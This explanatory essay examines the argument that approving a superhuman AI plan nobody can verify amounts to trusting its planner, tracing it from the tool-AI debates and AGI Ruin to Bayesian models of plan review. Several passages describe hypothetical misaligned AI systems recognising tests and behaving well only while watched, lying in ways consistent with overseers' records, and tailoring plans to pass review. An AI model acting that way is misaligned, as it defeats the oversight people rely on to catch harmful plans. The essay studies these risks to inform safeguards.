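# The argument that approving a superhuman plan you cannot verify amounts to trusting its planner

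## What does it mean to approve a plan you cannot check?

One way to use a very capable AI system is to let it propose plans but never act on its own. The system, called the *planner* here, searches for a plan, and nothing happens until a *reviewer*, which may be a person, group or system, has read and approved it. This arrangement is appealing because the reviewer can reject a bad plan whatever the planner was trying to achieve. Some AI safety researchers think this protection vanishes for plans beyond human understanding. They argue that if reviewers cannot work out what a plan will do, approving it amounts to trusting the planner.

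Programmers already work under a small version of this arrangement. Claude Code, Anthropic's tool for writing software, has a "plan mode" in which the AI model Claude reads a project's files, runs commands to explore it and writes a proposal, according to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*. In ordinary sessions, the tool blocks edits until the user approves. The user can accept the plan outright, accept it but review each edit, or send Claude back to keep planning. Claude then carries out the accepted plan. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents, against 3% of its single requests for permission. This suggests that people read the plans and have views about them, as one would expect when the plans concern their own code, but it doesn't show how well they understood the plans they accepted.

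Arbital's *Safe plan identification and verification*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, sets a more ambitious goal for the same kind of review. People would tell an AI system enough about a task for it to recognise success, and the system would find an acceptable way to achieve it without bad side effects. The user would then ask further questions to verify that the plan really is okay. The argument gives reason to doubt this last step.

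### The homeowner and the engineer

Suppose a homeowner hires an engineer to design a larger house, and the engineer returns with drawings and a price. The homeowner can count the rooms and compare the price with the budget, but can't tell from the drawings whether the beams will hold. That would require knowing the load on each beam, the strength of the timber, and how the ground under the walls behaves in a wet winter. The homeowner approves the design without knowing any of these things.

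The homeowner has *verified* the number of rooms in the plan. Verifying a plan means reaching justified confidence in its effects from the plan and one's own knowledge, without relying on the planner's aims. Even a hostile engineer could not make a drawing with four bedrooms show five. But the homeowner is *trusting* the engineer about the beams, because any confidence in them depends on beliefs about the engineer's aims and competence. Both matter, since a well-meaning engineer who cannot do the calculations may be as dangerous as a skilled one who buys cheap timber and keeps the difference.

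The homeowner understands the design only in part, as most people do with most of what they approve. Full understanding would mean being able to predict every effect of the design that the homeowner cares about. Partial understanding allows some of those predictions, which is enough to rule out a house with too few rooms or at twice the price. But a house can pass those checks and still fall down. How much partial understanding protects a reviewer depends on whether the features they can understand are also the ones that could do the damage.

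Lumbroso (2026), in *Cybernetic and Epistemic*, makes a related distinction between approving or rejecting an output and understanding it, for people who supervise AI systems that write code. Someone who understands nothing about the output can satisfy a rule that requires only approval. He also grades the reasons that may accompany a decision. A reason is legible if a third party can read it, contestable if it comes with a statement of what would overturn it, and verifiable if someone can check it against what the system does. The engineer might write that a beam is thirty centimetres deep because the span is six metres, and that a post in the middle would allow a shallower one. The homeowner can read that and argue about the post, but would need another engineer to verify it.

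Lumbroso has been in the homeowner's position. AI systems built a mobile app for him in a programming language that he never needed to read. He could verify the reasons that concerned the app's purpose by trying each thing it was supposed to let a person do. The reasons that concerned the code were legible and contestable to him, but he could not verify them.

It can be hard to tell from the outside whether an approved plan was verified. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) notes that in software, a proposed change that is easy to approve can look much like one that somebody has verified. A reviewer who skims does so because reading every altered branch and running the tests takes far more effort than clicking a button. An explanation from the planner may not help either. Lumbroso cites an experiment by Bansal and colleagues (2021) in which explanations made people readier to accept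 an AI system's recommendation whether or not it was correct. Later work he cites found that readers got better at telling right answers from wrong ones when they could verify something for themselves, either by checking a source or by noticing an inconsistency.

### Relying on someone and trusting them

Many philosophers use "trust" more narrowly than this. In *Trust and Antitrust* (1986), Annette Baier argued that trusting people, unlike merely relying on them, means counting on their good will. After somebody has poisoned food in the local shop, customers may still have to buy food there. They can rely on the shopkeeper's concern for profit to keep further poison out, but they trust the shopkeeper only if they also count on him or her to want them to come to no harm. Kant's neighbours, who used his regular habits as a clock, might have been disappointed if he slept in one day, but he would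 not have let them down. As a first approximation, Baier defines trust as "accepted vulnerability to another's possible but not expected ill will".

By that standard, talk of trusting an AI system may be a mistake. *Limits of trust in medical AI* (2025) applies Baier's distinction and concludes that AI systems are not suitable objects of this kind of trust because they have no good will towards anyone. *Healthy Distrust in AI systems* (2025) similarly questions what "trusting" AI could mean beyond reliance. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust*, critics of Baier's account object that people often trust strangers without presuming good will, and that a confidence trickster relies on a victim's good will without trusting the victim.

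The argument about superhuman plans doesn't depend on settling this dispute, because it needs only a thin sense of "trust". In this sense, a reviewer trusts a planner when their confidence in a plan depends on beliefs about the planner's aims and competence. The reviewer might believe in the planner's good will, or in something like the shopkeeper's interest in profit, so much of what Baier calls reliance counts as trust here. This is close to what the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls risk-assessment views, on which we trust people whenever we judge the risk of relying on them to be low, whatever their motives. Philosophers fault those views for blurring trust and reliance, but that does little harm here, since the contrast that matters is between confidence that comes from the plan and confidence that comes from the planner. Even a reviewer in the position of Kant's neighbours,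 who just expects the planner to go on as before, bases that expectation on the planner's record and not on the plan.

Baier's stress on vulnerability does apply here. She writes that to trust others is to leave them an opportunity to do harm, and trust usually leaves them some discretion as well, as when the engineer chooses the beams. According to the encyclopedia, people who monitor and constrain someone trust that person less, at least past a certain threshold. Reviewing plans is a form of monitoring meant to let people rely less on trust, and the argument is about whether it can still do that when the reviewer cannot follow the plan.

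### Plans that no human could have made

A *superhuman* planner finds plans in a given domain that no person or team could have found, because it knows or can work out things that they cannot. *AGI Ruin* (2022), an essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, illustrates the gap with an air conditioner. People in the thirteenth century who were shown the correct design still would not see why the air comes out cold, because the design uses physical laws they had never heard of. The homeowner could at least have hired a second engineer, but nobody in the thirteenth century could have filled that role.

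A planner is *misaligned* if it pursues goals that conflict with what the people responsible for it want. Burden (2023) defines an aligned system as one that behaves according to the values of a particular entity, which may be a person, an institution or humanity as a whole. A planner can be misaligned without malice. In Baier's example, a babysitter decides that the nursery would look better purple and starts painting it. He may have perfect good will, but nobody entrusted him with that task.

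People might ask an AI for a plan they cannot follow in order to end the *acute risk period*, the time during which some developer could build an AI system that causes an irreversible catastrophe. (LessWrong's *Acute Risk Period* also includes self-destruction by nuclear war.) The argument grew up around this very large task. MIRI (2017) reasoned backwards from a good long-term future. Humanity would first need a stable period in which to make decisions without haste, and that could not begin until the acute risk period ended. MIRI expected that ending it would take some new technology, and that the most likely way to get one soon enough was to have AI systems do the science and engineering.

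A *pivotal act* is an action that would stop anyone from later destroying the world with a misaligned AI. The stock example in *AGI Ruin* is burning all GPUs, the chips on which developers train AI systems. The essay uses it as a rough gauge of how much power such an act would take, and explicitly does not recommend it. Arbital's *Pivotal act* defines the term more broadly, as any action that makes a large positive difference a billion years later, but is strict about what qualifies. Raising human intelligence until the best enhanced people clearly outthink the smartest unenhanced people might qualify, but curing cancer does not, because it would leave the danger from AI unchanged.

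The same entry describes a case in which reviewers don't need to trust the planner. An AI system is confined so tightly that it can output only proofs of theorems that people chose in advance. A machine checks each proof and then discards it. The system's aims would not matter even if it were far better than any human mathematician, so superhuman ability does not by itself make an output impossible to check. But Arbital notes that nobody has an obvious way to save the world by learning that particular theorems are provable.

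### The argument in brief

Informally, the argument is that a plan strong enough to end the acute risk period will depend on things that the planner has worked out and its reviewers have not, so the reviewers cannot tell from the plan what it will do. If they approve it anyway, they are relying on a belief that the planner was aiming at a good outcome and knew how to reach it. Any good grounds they have for that belief must be ones they had before they read the plan.

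MIRI stated without qualification in a 2022 essay that no output of an artificial general intelligence is both checkable by humans and able, once checked, to save the world safely. MIRI's bar for safety here is low, since it would accept an AI system that carries out such a task with less than a fifty percent chance of killing more than a billion people. It claims that reviewers could not get even that much assurance by inspecting what the system proposes.

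If that is right, human approval is no safeguard against a misaligned planner. Suppose ten in every hundred engineers skimp on the beams, and their drawings look like everyone else's. A homeowner who studies a set of drawings and approves it still has a one-in-ten chance of bad beams. Now suppose half of the engineers who skimp give themselves away with an odd price. The homeowner rejects those five designs, and five of the remaining ninety-five are bad, or one in nineteen. Review helps to the extent that bad plans fail it more often than good ones do. According to the argument, that difference is roughly zero when a superhuman planner is misaligned, because the planner can foresee what its reviewers look for and give it to them.

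Review would still have some other uses. A planner with good aims can misread an instruction, and a reviewer may catch the mistake, such as a bathroom missing from a house plan. An institution may also want a named person to be accountable for the decision. But if a developer suspected that its AI system was misaligned, a reviewer's approval would not be a reason to think the plan was safe. The developer would have to base that judgment on what it knew about the planner, or not use the plan.

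## Where did the argument come from?

The argument began as a reply to people who wanted AI systems to make suggestions and leave the acting to humans. In May 2011 Holden Karnofsky, who helped run the charity evaluator GiveWell, was assessing the Singularity Institute, the nonprofit now called MIRI. He discussed it by phone and email with Jaan Tallinn, one of its supporters, and they edited the exchange into a transcript (Karnofsky and Tallinn, 2011). Karnofsky reasoned that if a computer could calculate how the world would respond to different actions, it could report the answer and do nothing else. He wrote the program out in two lines, one to make a prediction from some data and a hypothetical action, and one to print the prediction.

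Tallinn worried that somebody would remove the human reader. Anyone could connect the predictor to a trivial "master" program that repeatedly queried it for which packets to send over the internet and then sent them. If the master program were designed to lower the oxygen content of the atmosphere, the result would be disastrous. Karnofsky agreed that the predictor would be enormously dangerous, though mainly because a person could use it to gain control of the world. Both dangers came from what people might do with good predictions, and neither required a misleading plan.

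### A tool that only shows plans

A year later Karnofsky (2012), in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, turned the idea into an objection to the Institute's work. He distinguished a "tool" from an "agent" by writing a short set of instructions for each. Both first calculate which action would maximise some parameter P, given data D. The agent then carries out that action, whereas the tool summarises the calculation for its user, including the action, its probable effects along the way, and other actions that would also score well. His example of a tool was Google Maps, which scores possible routes and displays the best one, but lets a driver who dislikes it change a setting and get another.

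*Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2*, a discussion thread that reprints this part of the essay, gives his reasons for thinking a tool would be much safer. He argued that a tool has no overarching goal that it could advance by deceiving people. It might misread a question and rank the wrong option first, but people could examine its reasoning without worrying that it was trying to mislead them. He also thought that intelligence probably involves listing and scoring actions before taking any, so programmers could leave out the instruction to act. In effect, he expected people to verify the tool's plans using its summary.

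Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Institute, replied in *Reply to Holden on ‘Tool AI’* (2012). He listed four things that the proposal left unexplained: how the system would work out what its user wanted, model the world, search when it could not try every action, and explain what it found. He doubted that Google Maps showed much about how the search would work. Nobody can solve every Rubik's Cube in twenty moves by unaided thought, but people managed it by studying the puzzle for decades and writing a program that used a better method than their own. A planner would also need to do original research to outdo human planners.

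The trouble with explanation is closer to this argument. Someone who asks why the chess computer Deep Blue recommends a pawn move gets back a tree of billions of possible continuations. If they ask why a certain DNA sequence will produce a protein that cures cancer, they can't even confirm that the protein will fold into the promised shape. Yudkowsky expected users to tire of answers they had to take on faith and to demand a system whose plans they could understand.

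But that demand changes what the system searches for. He borrowed an example from a commenter, Viliam_Bur, in which a patient asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease. The system tells him he will inevitably die soon. The patient kills himself, and the disease is gone at no cost. Here the system is scored on whether people believe its predictions, not on whether the result is good for them. If designers score it on the result instead, it may tell people something false because believing it would lead them to the outcome the system counts as good.

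The protein example is weaker than it looks, because even in 2012 a laboratory could have made the protein and examined its shape. Someone who could not verify the claim by reading it might have checked it by experiment, which works as long as a failed trial does little harm. Yudkowsky also did not claim that human approval was worthless. He had thought about what people gain, and how much, when a human approves an AI's suggestion, but admitted he hadn't made much progress on stating it precisely.

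Stuart Armstrong's *Tools versus agents* (2012) examined the summary more closely. Suppose people ask a superintelligent tool to prevent human suffering, and it offers two plans, one to kill everyone and the other to cure all diseases. Anybody could choose correctly from those descriptions, but a real plan would consist of steps such as funding a particular laboratory and emailing a particular politician, or of a long sequence of commands to type. Nobody could tell from the steps which plan they were reading, so they would have to rely on the summary.

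Armstrong then asked how the system would decide what made a summary good. If the test is whether people will later agree that it was good, the top plan might be to kill everyone under the label "cure all humans", or to rewire people's minds so that they agree, depending on how designers define "agree". People could not find a better test by comparing summaries, because they would not know what the summaries described. They could train the system on toy problems and make spot-checks, which he thought was better than nothing.

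Armstrong did see one advantage in a tool. People following a disguised plan to kill everyone one at a time would become suspicious after the second death and stop. A system that foresaw this would not recommend the plan, because it would fail. But after the system had discarded every plan that people would interrupt, the remaining plans would include some that people would never want to stop and others that they would want to stop only when it was too late. Armstrong judged a tool only slightly safer than an unconfined agent.

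One commenter objected that Armstrong had assumed an opaque system, when many AI systems at the time stored their knowledge in a form people could read. The objection was fair in 2012, but developers have since mostly built large neural networks, which store what they learn as numbers that nobody can read directly.

### Why the plans had to be so powerful

The exchange over tool AI did not settle how ambitious a plan people would need. If modest plans were enough, reviewers could reject any plan they didn't understand. By 2021 Yudkowsky had tied the question to a pivotal act, and he explained why in a conversation with Ngo that September. He expected that, at best, there would be a period of three months to two years when only a few developers had artificial general intelligence (AGI), and that one of them would have to use it to perform the act in that time. As far as he could tell, people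 could not perform the act without AGI, because otherwise they could already do it.

Their exchange opened a series of conversations that MIRI arranged in late 2021. Rohin Shah, who wrote the Alignment Newsletter, drafted a summary of the debate that November, and he and Yudkowsky discussed its wording in *Shah and Yudkowsky on alignment failures*. In Shah's summary, developers will keep improving AI until they reach AGI, after which either the world ends or somebody uses the AI system for a pivotal act. Both outcomes require a plan that changes the world enormously. The simplest way to produce such a plan is to forecast what might happen, weigh the consequences, and look for obstacles and ways around them, which Shah called "consequentialist" reasoning. If a system had only a long list of shallow rules of thumb, its plan would soon go wrong.

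According to Shah's summary, developers select AI systems that do impressive things, and this eventually favours systems that search in the way just described. But the selection does not determine which goals the plans serve. Most goals are easier to reach for a system that survives and gains power, so Shah concluded that people should expect catastrophe unless they found a way to constrain those goals. Yudkowsky would accept only that they should expect it "by default", because he did not want to rule out other solutions in advance. He also objected to the phrase "main argument", because he had been answering specific questions from the AI researcher Richard Ngo.

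Ngo had suggested building general AI systems that state plans without executing them, the same idea as Karnofsky's tool. According to Shah, Yudkowsky replied that the plan itself is the danger. People can cause their own extinction by carrying out a plan they do not understand, if the system made it for a goal other than the one they meant. This applies to Karnofsky's tool even if he was right that it would have no motives, because a search for the wrong thing can produce a lethal plan without any wish to deceive. Yudkowsky added that developers could avoid the problem by making the plans too weak to have superhuman consequences, but that the system would then be no more strategically useful than a rock.

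Shah was more hopeful. He pointed out that a stated plan could cause extinction only if it were so complicated that the people carrying it out didn't realise where it led. He thought there was a real chance that this need for complexity would protect people until AI systems became intelligent enough for a pivotal act. So he and Yudkowsky disagreed about whether a planner would become good enough to end the acute risk period before plans became too complicated for anyone to follow. Yudkowsky pictured megabytes of instructions for tiny manipulators laying trillions of atoms in place, and said that no human could check what all of them were for. Neither could test his expectation, because nobody had such a plan to examine.

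### Four points in *AGI Ruin*

Yudkowsky made his case most bluntly in *AGI Ruin* in June 2022. The piece, which MIRI also published, gives a numbered list of reasons to expect AGI to kill everyone, four of which directly concern reviewing plans.

Point 28 is that the AI system is smarter than its reviewers in whatever domain they use it, so they cannot go through all the possibilities it examines or foresee all the consequences of its output. It also searches options they would never have considered.

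Point 29 is that people cannot tell by inspecting an output whether its effects will be good, because those effects depend on a vast and partly unknown reality. This would be true even if the planner were no cleverer than its reviewers. The effects of a new tax, for example, also depend on a world that nobody fully understands.

Point 30 connects both of these difficulties with the pivotal act, and is the source of the premise that such a plan rests on things its reviewers have not worked out. The AI system knows at least that a certain sequence of actions leads to the desired result. Yudkowsky compares reviewing that sequence with facing a hostile person as intelligent as oneself. Nobody could promise to foresee every effect of that person's actions, so an AI system whose effects people could always foresee would have to be much weaker than they are. He therefore claims that no pivotal output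 is "humanly checkable".

The argument moves quickly from the claim that a reviewer can't work out *all* of a plan's results to the claim that the reviewer can't check the plan. A reviewer might miss many effects and still establish that none of them will kill everyone. The unknown fact might also be easy to confirm once somebody has stated it. Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, soon replied that checking is far easier than finding in nearly every field of research. Experiments could have settled the question of the protein, but they help less with a pivotal act because, as MIRI's essay points out, nobody gets a thousand failed tries at burning all the GPUs.

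The example of an air conditioner that would baffle people in the thirteenth century comes from point 36, where Yudkowsky uses it to make a different point, about attempts to keep an AI system confined. There, the poorly understood machine is the human mind. Optical illusions and hypnosis show that some stimuli affect people in ways they cannot explain. He argues that a superintelligence might defeat its operators with a strategy they would not understand even if they saw it. On this view, just reading a plan can be dangerous, because the plan can affect the reviewer. But illusions and hypnosis have fairly limited effects, and it is a large extrapolation from them to a text that overpowers a group of careful readers.

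### Confidence from the plan or from the planner

*AGI Ruin* left open what people might base their judgment on if they couldn't rely on checking the output. Nate Soares, then MIRI's executive director, took up that question in November 2022 in *How could we know that an AGI system will have good consequences*, posted under his forum name (So8res, 2022). He asked readers to imagine that they were about to launch an AGI and were at least 50% confident that it would perform a pivotal act and end the acute risk period in a good way. He then asked why they thought they knew that.

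He sorted the possible answers into output evaluation, cognitive interpretability and heavy precedent. *Output evaluation* means justifying the use of an AI system by checking what it produces, not how it thinks or how it has behaved before. Soares's example is a system that only outputs plans, where people have reviewed the plan and are confident in it "in a way that screens off" any worry about misalignment. The phrase comes from probability theory. If G stands for the plan turning out well, the plan screens off the planner's aims when

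P(G | plan, planner's aims) = P(G | plan),

where both probabilities are the reviewer's. A reviewer in this position who discovered that the planner was hostile would be no less confident in the plan. The homeowner passes this test on the number of bedrooms and fails it on the beams.

Cognitive interpretability gives people a different kind of confidence. They may not know exactly what the AI system will do, but they understand its thinking well enough to be sure that it never considered killing anyone. With heavy precedent, confidence comes from the system's record. It has succeeded at many similar tasks, its developers have trained out the faults they found, and the new task is close enough to the old ones for them to expect similar results.

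Soares considered all of these more or less doomed. He rejected output evaluation because people cannot judge whether a plan to end the acute risk period would work, and because a real plan branches as its planner learns more. He illustrated this with a DNA design and a programme of laboratory research. He rejected precedent because he knew of no pivotal act with safe, smaller versions that developers could practise on, and because a system clever enough to design world-changing technology could probably also tell a practice run from the real thing. He was least sure of his case against cognitive interpretability, where he saw many researchers putting their effort. He doubted it would work because developers train minds instead of building them, and so understand little of what goes on inside.

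Soares's scheme made the argument more useful. *AGI Ruin* lists the failure of checking as one of many dangers, while Soares treats it as the failure of one source of confidence, so people can then ask whether the other sources are any better.

The claim that approving such a plan amounts to trusting its planner then emerged in a discussion under the post. One reader doubted that checking was impossible even in theory. If the AI system wrote the alignment textbook that researchers would otherwise produce far in the future, the reader argued, a group of smart people could study it for months before acting on it. Someone replied that people might be unable to tell this textbook from a manipulative imitation, and that everyone has found an argument compelling and realised much later that it was wrong.

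Another commenter agreed with Soares but thought his argument needed a small addition. People could judge the quality of some kinds of pivotal plan, this commenter wrote, but would wrongly think they could judge others. So a reviewer's certainty that they would have noticed a flaw is not enough. The reviewer also needs an argument that this AI system would not try to deceive them, or would not search through dangerous plans. But anyone who depends on such an argument is essentially no longer "relying on the plan verification step".

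This is more careful than point 30, because on this view people can check some pivotal plans but have difficulty knowing which ones. The reader who had proposed the textbook replied that people could accept only the kinds of plan on which they would be hard to fool. They would then have to identify those kinds correctly without the planner's help.

The commenter's last step may also go too far, because a reviewer can have some reason to trust the planner and still learn something from the plan. The homeowner's review nearly halved the risk of bad beams, even though any remaining confidence depended on how many engineers were honest.

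### From one act to a programme of research

In the September 2021 conversation, Ngo had proposed that the pivotal act might be to make progress on alignment faster than humans can. According to the transcript, he and Yudkowsky disagreed about whether this would be safer than acting on the world. Ngo saw it as solving intellectual problems, but Yudkowsky replied that every output affects the world, whatever its makers call it. Yudkowsky thought alignment research was a worse choice than engineering tiny machines, because a system good at the research would have to write AI code and model human psychology in great detail. Shah wished they had spent longer on this point. He expected AI systems to become less shallow gradually, so some might be able to help with the research before they became dangerous.

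Others questioned the focus on a single act. *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, a response to *AGI Ruin*, accepted that no AI system weak enough to be harmless could prevent everyone else from building a dangerous one, but it considered longer processes as well as single acts. Soares had assumed that an early AGI could gain a decisive advantage over the rest of the world. He admitted that he had trouble picturing the slower transition that many others expected, and that he was not a good person to say where confidence could come from if it happened.

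By 2025 and 2026, much of the discussion was about that slower transition. Researchers focused less on a single plan to save the world and more on when to hand alignment research over to AI systems. Some proposed conditions for *deference*, which means letting AI systems do work or make decisions that people can no longer check. Reviewers would then face a long series of research results. They could test many of these before relying on them, and most would do little damage if wrong. But later results would build on earlier ones, and the AI systems would eventually do work that their reviewers could not follow.

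## Which premises does the argument need?

Reviewers may face one plan to end the acute risk period or the latest in a long run of research results. The argument has the same structure either way. Reconstructed from MIRI's essay and the discussion under Soares's post, it has four premises:

1. Any plan useful enough for the task is too complex for its reviewers to model, so they cannot work out from the plan what it would do.
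2. Review therefore passes harmful plans about as often as good ones.
3. The planner's goals decide which of the plans that would pass it proposes.
4. The reviewers have no other evidence about what the plan would do.

The conclusion is that people who approve such a plan have no more reason to expect a good result than they had to trust the planner before reading it. If any premise is false, they may have more reason than that.

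The premise that useful plans are too complex for reviewers to model must cover every useful plan, because if even one were simple enough, reviewers could wait for it and reject the rest. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On AGI Ruin*, thinks that people could check solutions to many practical problems without being able to find them, as they can with proofs, but he doubts that this holds for designing proteins or tiny machines. The premise must also hold for reviewers who try hard, because an institution can replace one who only skims.

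Reviewers can sometimes spot a harmful plan that is too complex for them to model, just as an odd price exposed half of the dishonest engineers. So the "therefore" in the second premise needs a reason why harmful plans would look as good as the others. An obvious one is that the planner is trying to deceive its reviewers, but *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) describes another that requires no bad intent. In its scenario, AI agents do alignment research and help assess whether the next generation of agents is safe. If developers train the agents on human approval, the agents lose the mistakes that reviewers notice and keep the ones that reviewers miss. The agents may also make mistakes that no human would, such as naming a file "scheming_test.py" and so tipping off the model under test. Bowkis and colleagues accept that many such errors are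 still fairly easy to catch, so their argument is a reason to expect review to get worse, not evidence that it has already failed.

Suppose next that review fails but the planner's goals do not affect what it proposes, perhaps because it picks at random from the plans that would pass. The risk of approving a harmful plan would then depend on how many of those plans are harmful. The reviewers would be gambling, but they would not be trusting the planner's aims, since learning that it was hostile would not change the risk.

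Other evidence can be about the plan or about the planner. Reviewers who test part of a plan in a laboratory learn about the plan, and may no longer need to rely on the planner's aims. They might also study the planner, examining an AI system's behaviour and inner workings to judge whether what it does on tasks they can check well will carry over to tasks they can't. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, Carlsmith calls this process-focused evaluation, as opposed to evaluation of outputs. Approval based on this kind of evaluation would still amount to trust, but the trust would have better grounds.

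### How much a passing plan should raise confidence

A small calculation makes the second premise exact. It is only an illustration, since nobody has measured these numbers for any real planner. Suppose every planner is either trustworthy and proposes good plans, or untrustworthy and proposes harmful ones. Let *a* be the share of plans from trustworthy planners that pass review, and *b* the share of plans from untrustworthy planners that pass. Bayes' rule then gives

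odds that the planner is trustworthy, once its plan has passed = odds beforehand × a/b.

Suppose the reviewers are initially 80% confident that the planner is trustworthy, and that they approve a plan with probability a = 0.9 if its planner is trustworthy and b = 0.09 if not. Out of 1,000 such planners, 800 are trustworthy and 200 are not, and the reviewers approve plans from 720 of the first group and 18 of the second. So 720 of the 738 approved plans come from trustworthy planners, and the reviewers can be about 97.6% confident in the planner of any approved plan.

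If b rises to 0.9, the reviewers approve 180 plans from untrustworthy planners, so trustworthy planners account for 720 of the 900 approved plans, or 80%. The reviewers have read every plan and are exactly as confident that a planner is trustworthy as they were before. Approving a plan amounts to trusting its planner, in the strict sense, when a = b.

Stricter review does not by itself make approval better evidence that a planner is trustworthy. If reviewers cut both pass rates from 90% to 10%, they approve far fewer plans, but one in five approved plans still comes from an untrustworthy planner. A pass can even be evidence against the planner. An honest planner might list risks that make its reviewers nervous, while a dishonest one leaves them out. If that made a = 0.6 and b = 0.9, a pass would lower the reviewers' confidence in the planner from 80% to about 73%.

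Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues (2025), in *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour*, do the same calculation for tests of an AI system. A company thinks a coding assistant is as likely to be misaligned as not, and gives it 1,000 tests. If a misaligned assistant would write insecure code 1% of the time whether or not it was being tested, passing every test brings the odds that it is misaligned below 1 in 20,000. But if the assistant can recognise a test, it can write secure code until the tests are over, and the odds stay even. Chen, Ghersengorin and Petersen (2024), in *Imperfect Recall and AI Delegation*, call such a test "worthless". A planner that submits its plan for approval is in much the same position as an assistant that can recognise tests, since it can expect somebody to read the plan.

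Sending plans back for another try brings a and b closer together. In *More on Some of the Plans We Critiqued in the Book*, an online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares point out that developers can keep asking an AI system for ideas until the ideas are too complicated for them to spot any flaws, but the flaws will still be there. If reviewers with the original pass rates of 0.9 and 0.09 allow up to ten fresh attempts, nearly every trustworthy planner gets a plan approved, but so do about 61% of the untrustworthy ones, and confidence in an approved plan falls from 97.6% to 87%.

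Reviewers can avoid most of this by counting a planner's attempts. A planner that passes on its second attempt deserves about 81% confidence, and one that passes on its third only 33%, because a trustworthy planner would rarely fail twice. These figures assume that the planner learns nothing from a rejection. A capable planner surely would learn, which would make its later attempts harder to judge than its first.

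Reviewers most need to know b, which is also the hardest number to estimate. They can estimate a by reviewing plans they already know turned out well. To estimate b, they would need harmful plans from a planner as capable as the one that worries them. Harmful plans from a weaker planner would probably be easier to spot, so using them would make the reviewers look better than they are.

### Revealing a bad planner and limiting the harm

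Review can protect people by revealing that a planner is untrustworthy, and the odds concern only this protection. Review can also limit the harm an untrustworthy planner does with a plan that passes.

Chen and colleagues call these effects screening and disciplining. They analyse a developer who can hide from an AI system whether it is in a test or doing real work. Screening occurs because a misaligned system sometimes misbehaves during a test and gives itself away. Disciplining means that a misaligned system that passes the tests still behaves well some of the time, because it follows the same rule in both settings and a system that misbehaved too often would rarely pass.

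In the version by Kovařík and colleagues, the coding assistant faces 1,000 tests followed by 10,000 real uses and cannot tell which is which. If it gains from each piece of insecure code in real use and is otherwise indifferent between writing secure code and not being used at all, its best policy is to write insecure code about once in 1,000 times. It then has a 37% chance of passing every test, and if it passes, it writes insecure code in about ten of the real uses. Passing would raise a company's confidence that the assistant is aligned only from 50% to 73%, but a misaligned assistant that passed would do about a thousandth of the damage it could have done.

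Testing deters a misaligned assistant only if the testers recognise bad code when they see it. Kovařík and colleagues also consider an assistant that can "pretend", that is, serve its own ends in a way the testers cannot detect. A misaligned assistant with that option would never simply comply. A superhuman planner could do the same by proposing a harmful plan that no reviewer can tell from a good one, so the threat of being caught would do little to deter it.

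Some limits hold even when nobody can detect anything. In *Friend or Foe*, Fudenberg and Liang (2025) imagine designers who know that a risky treatment would help 40% of patients but not which ones. The designers ask an AI system how the need for treatment relates to an attribute that splits the patients into groups of 40% and 60%. Suppose the smaller group is exactly the one that needs treatment. A misaligned system can report that nobody in the smaller group needs it and that two thirds of the larger group do. Two thirds of 60% is 40%, so the report agrees with everything the designers know. They then treat the larger group, where nobody needs it, and leave the smaller group untreated.

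The designers can't catch this lie by checking it against their records, but they can control how much harm a lie could do. Suppose that only 25% of patients need the treatment, and that the attribute separates 1% of them from the other 99%. Whatever the system reports, at most about a quarter of the larger group can need treatment, so the designers will never treat that group. A false report can therefore lead them to mistreat at most 1% of the patients. The designers have this protection even though a misaligned system passes every check here, just as an aligned one does (a = b = 1 in the odds calculation).

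The homeowner could get the same kind of protection by approving only a detached garage. The drawings won't show whether the engineer skimped on the beams, but at worst the roof would fall and damage the car.

We can compare the two protections, again with invented numbers, by keeping the 80% starting confidence and assuming that an unrestricted bad plan does 100 units of harm and a good plan does none.

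| What review achieves | Approved plans that are harmful | Harm from each | Average harm per approved plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither protection (b = 0.9) | 20% | 100 | 20 |
| Reveals bad planners (b = 0.09) | 2.4% | 100 | 2.4 |
| Limits harm only (b = 0.9) | 20% | 1 | 0.2 |

In this example, reviewers who learn nothing about the planner do twelve times better than reviewers who catch nine in ten harmful plans. A looser limit would reverse the order but still give the first group some protection. So the second premise is too weak. The argument needs a premise that review passes harmful plans as often as good ones and does not reduce the harm those plans can do.

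A limit also reduces the trust that approval requires. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (Herrmann, Qian and colleagues, 2025) models a person deciding whether to hand choices to an AI system. To hand over every possible choice, she would need what the paper calls total trust: whenever she learns that the system expects some quantity to be at least *t*, she must expect it to be at least *t* too. If the system's values might differ from hers, she would also need them to be very nearly the same.

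She needs much less than this to hand over a narrow set of choices. People let a financial adviser invest their money although the adviser charges fees they would rather not pay. In another of the paper's examples, a woman who has no idea whether it will rain must accept or refuse a bet on it. She is better off letting the system choose for her, even though she thinks it is much too cautious and would overrule some of its choices if she knew its forecast. Approving a plan is closer to the bet on rain if the reviewers have verified a limit on its effects, and closer to handing over any choice at all if no limit is known.

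However, limiting an AI system's influence also limits how much it can help. In Fudenberg and Liang's model, a system that can mislead the designers about only 1% of patients can help only that 1%. Widening its influence improves the best case but makes the worst case worse. Reviewers of a long research programme might accept that tradeoff and approve small steps. It is less attractive for a pivotal act, which requires wide influence. A plan to burn 1% of all GPUs would be much safer than a plan to burn all of them, but it wouldn't stop anyone from building a misaligned AI.

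### All of the effects, or enough of them?

The first premise can mean two things. The weaker reading is that every useful plan has some effects its reviewers cannot predict. This is almost certainly true, but it is also true of plans as simple as building a garden fence. The stronger reading, and the only one that would make review useless, is that reviewers cannot predict enough of the effects to tell whether the plan would be a catastrophe.

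Point 30 of *AGI Ruin* uses the first claim to support the second, and MIRI's comparison with a hostile person of equal intelligence leaves the same gap. A bank that gives a dishonest customer a card with a £200 limit doesn't know what he will buy or whom he will cheat. But it knows, without having to judge his character, that he can't take more than £200 of its money with the card.

MIRI's own safety standard also requires much less than foreseeing everything. Reviewers would only have to know enough about a plan's effects to think it probably would not kill more than a billion people.

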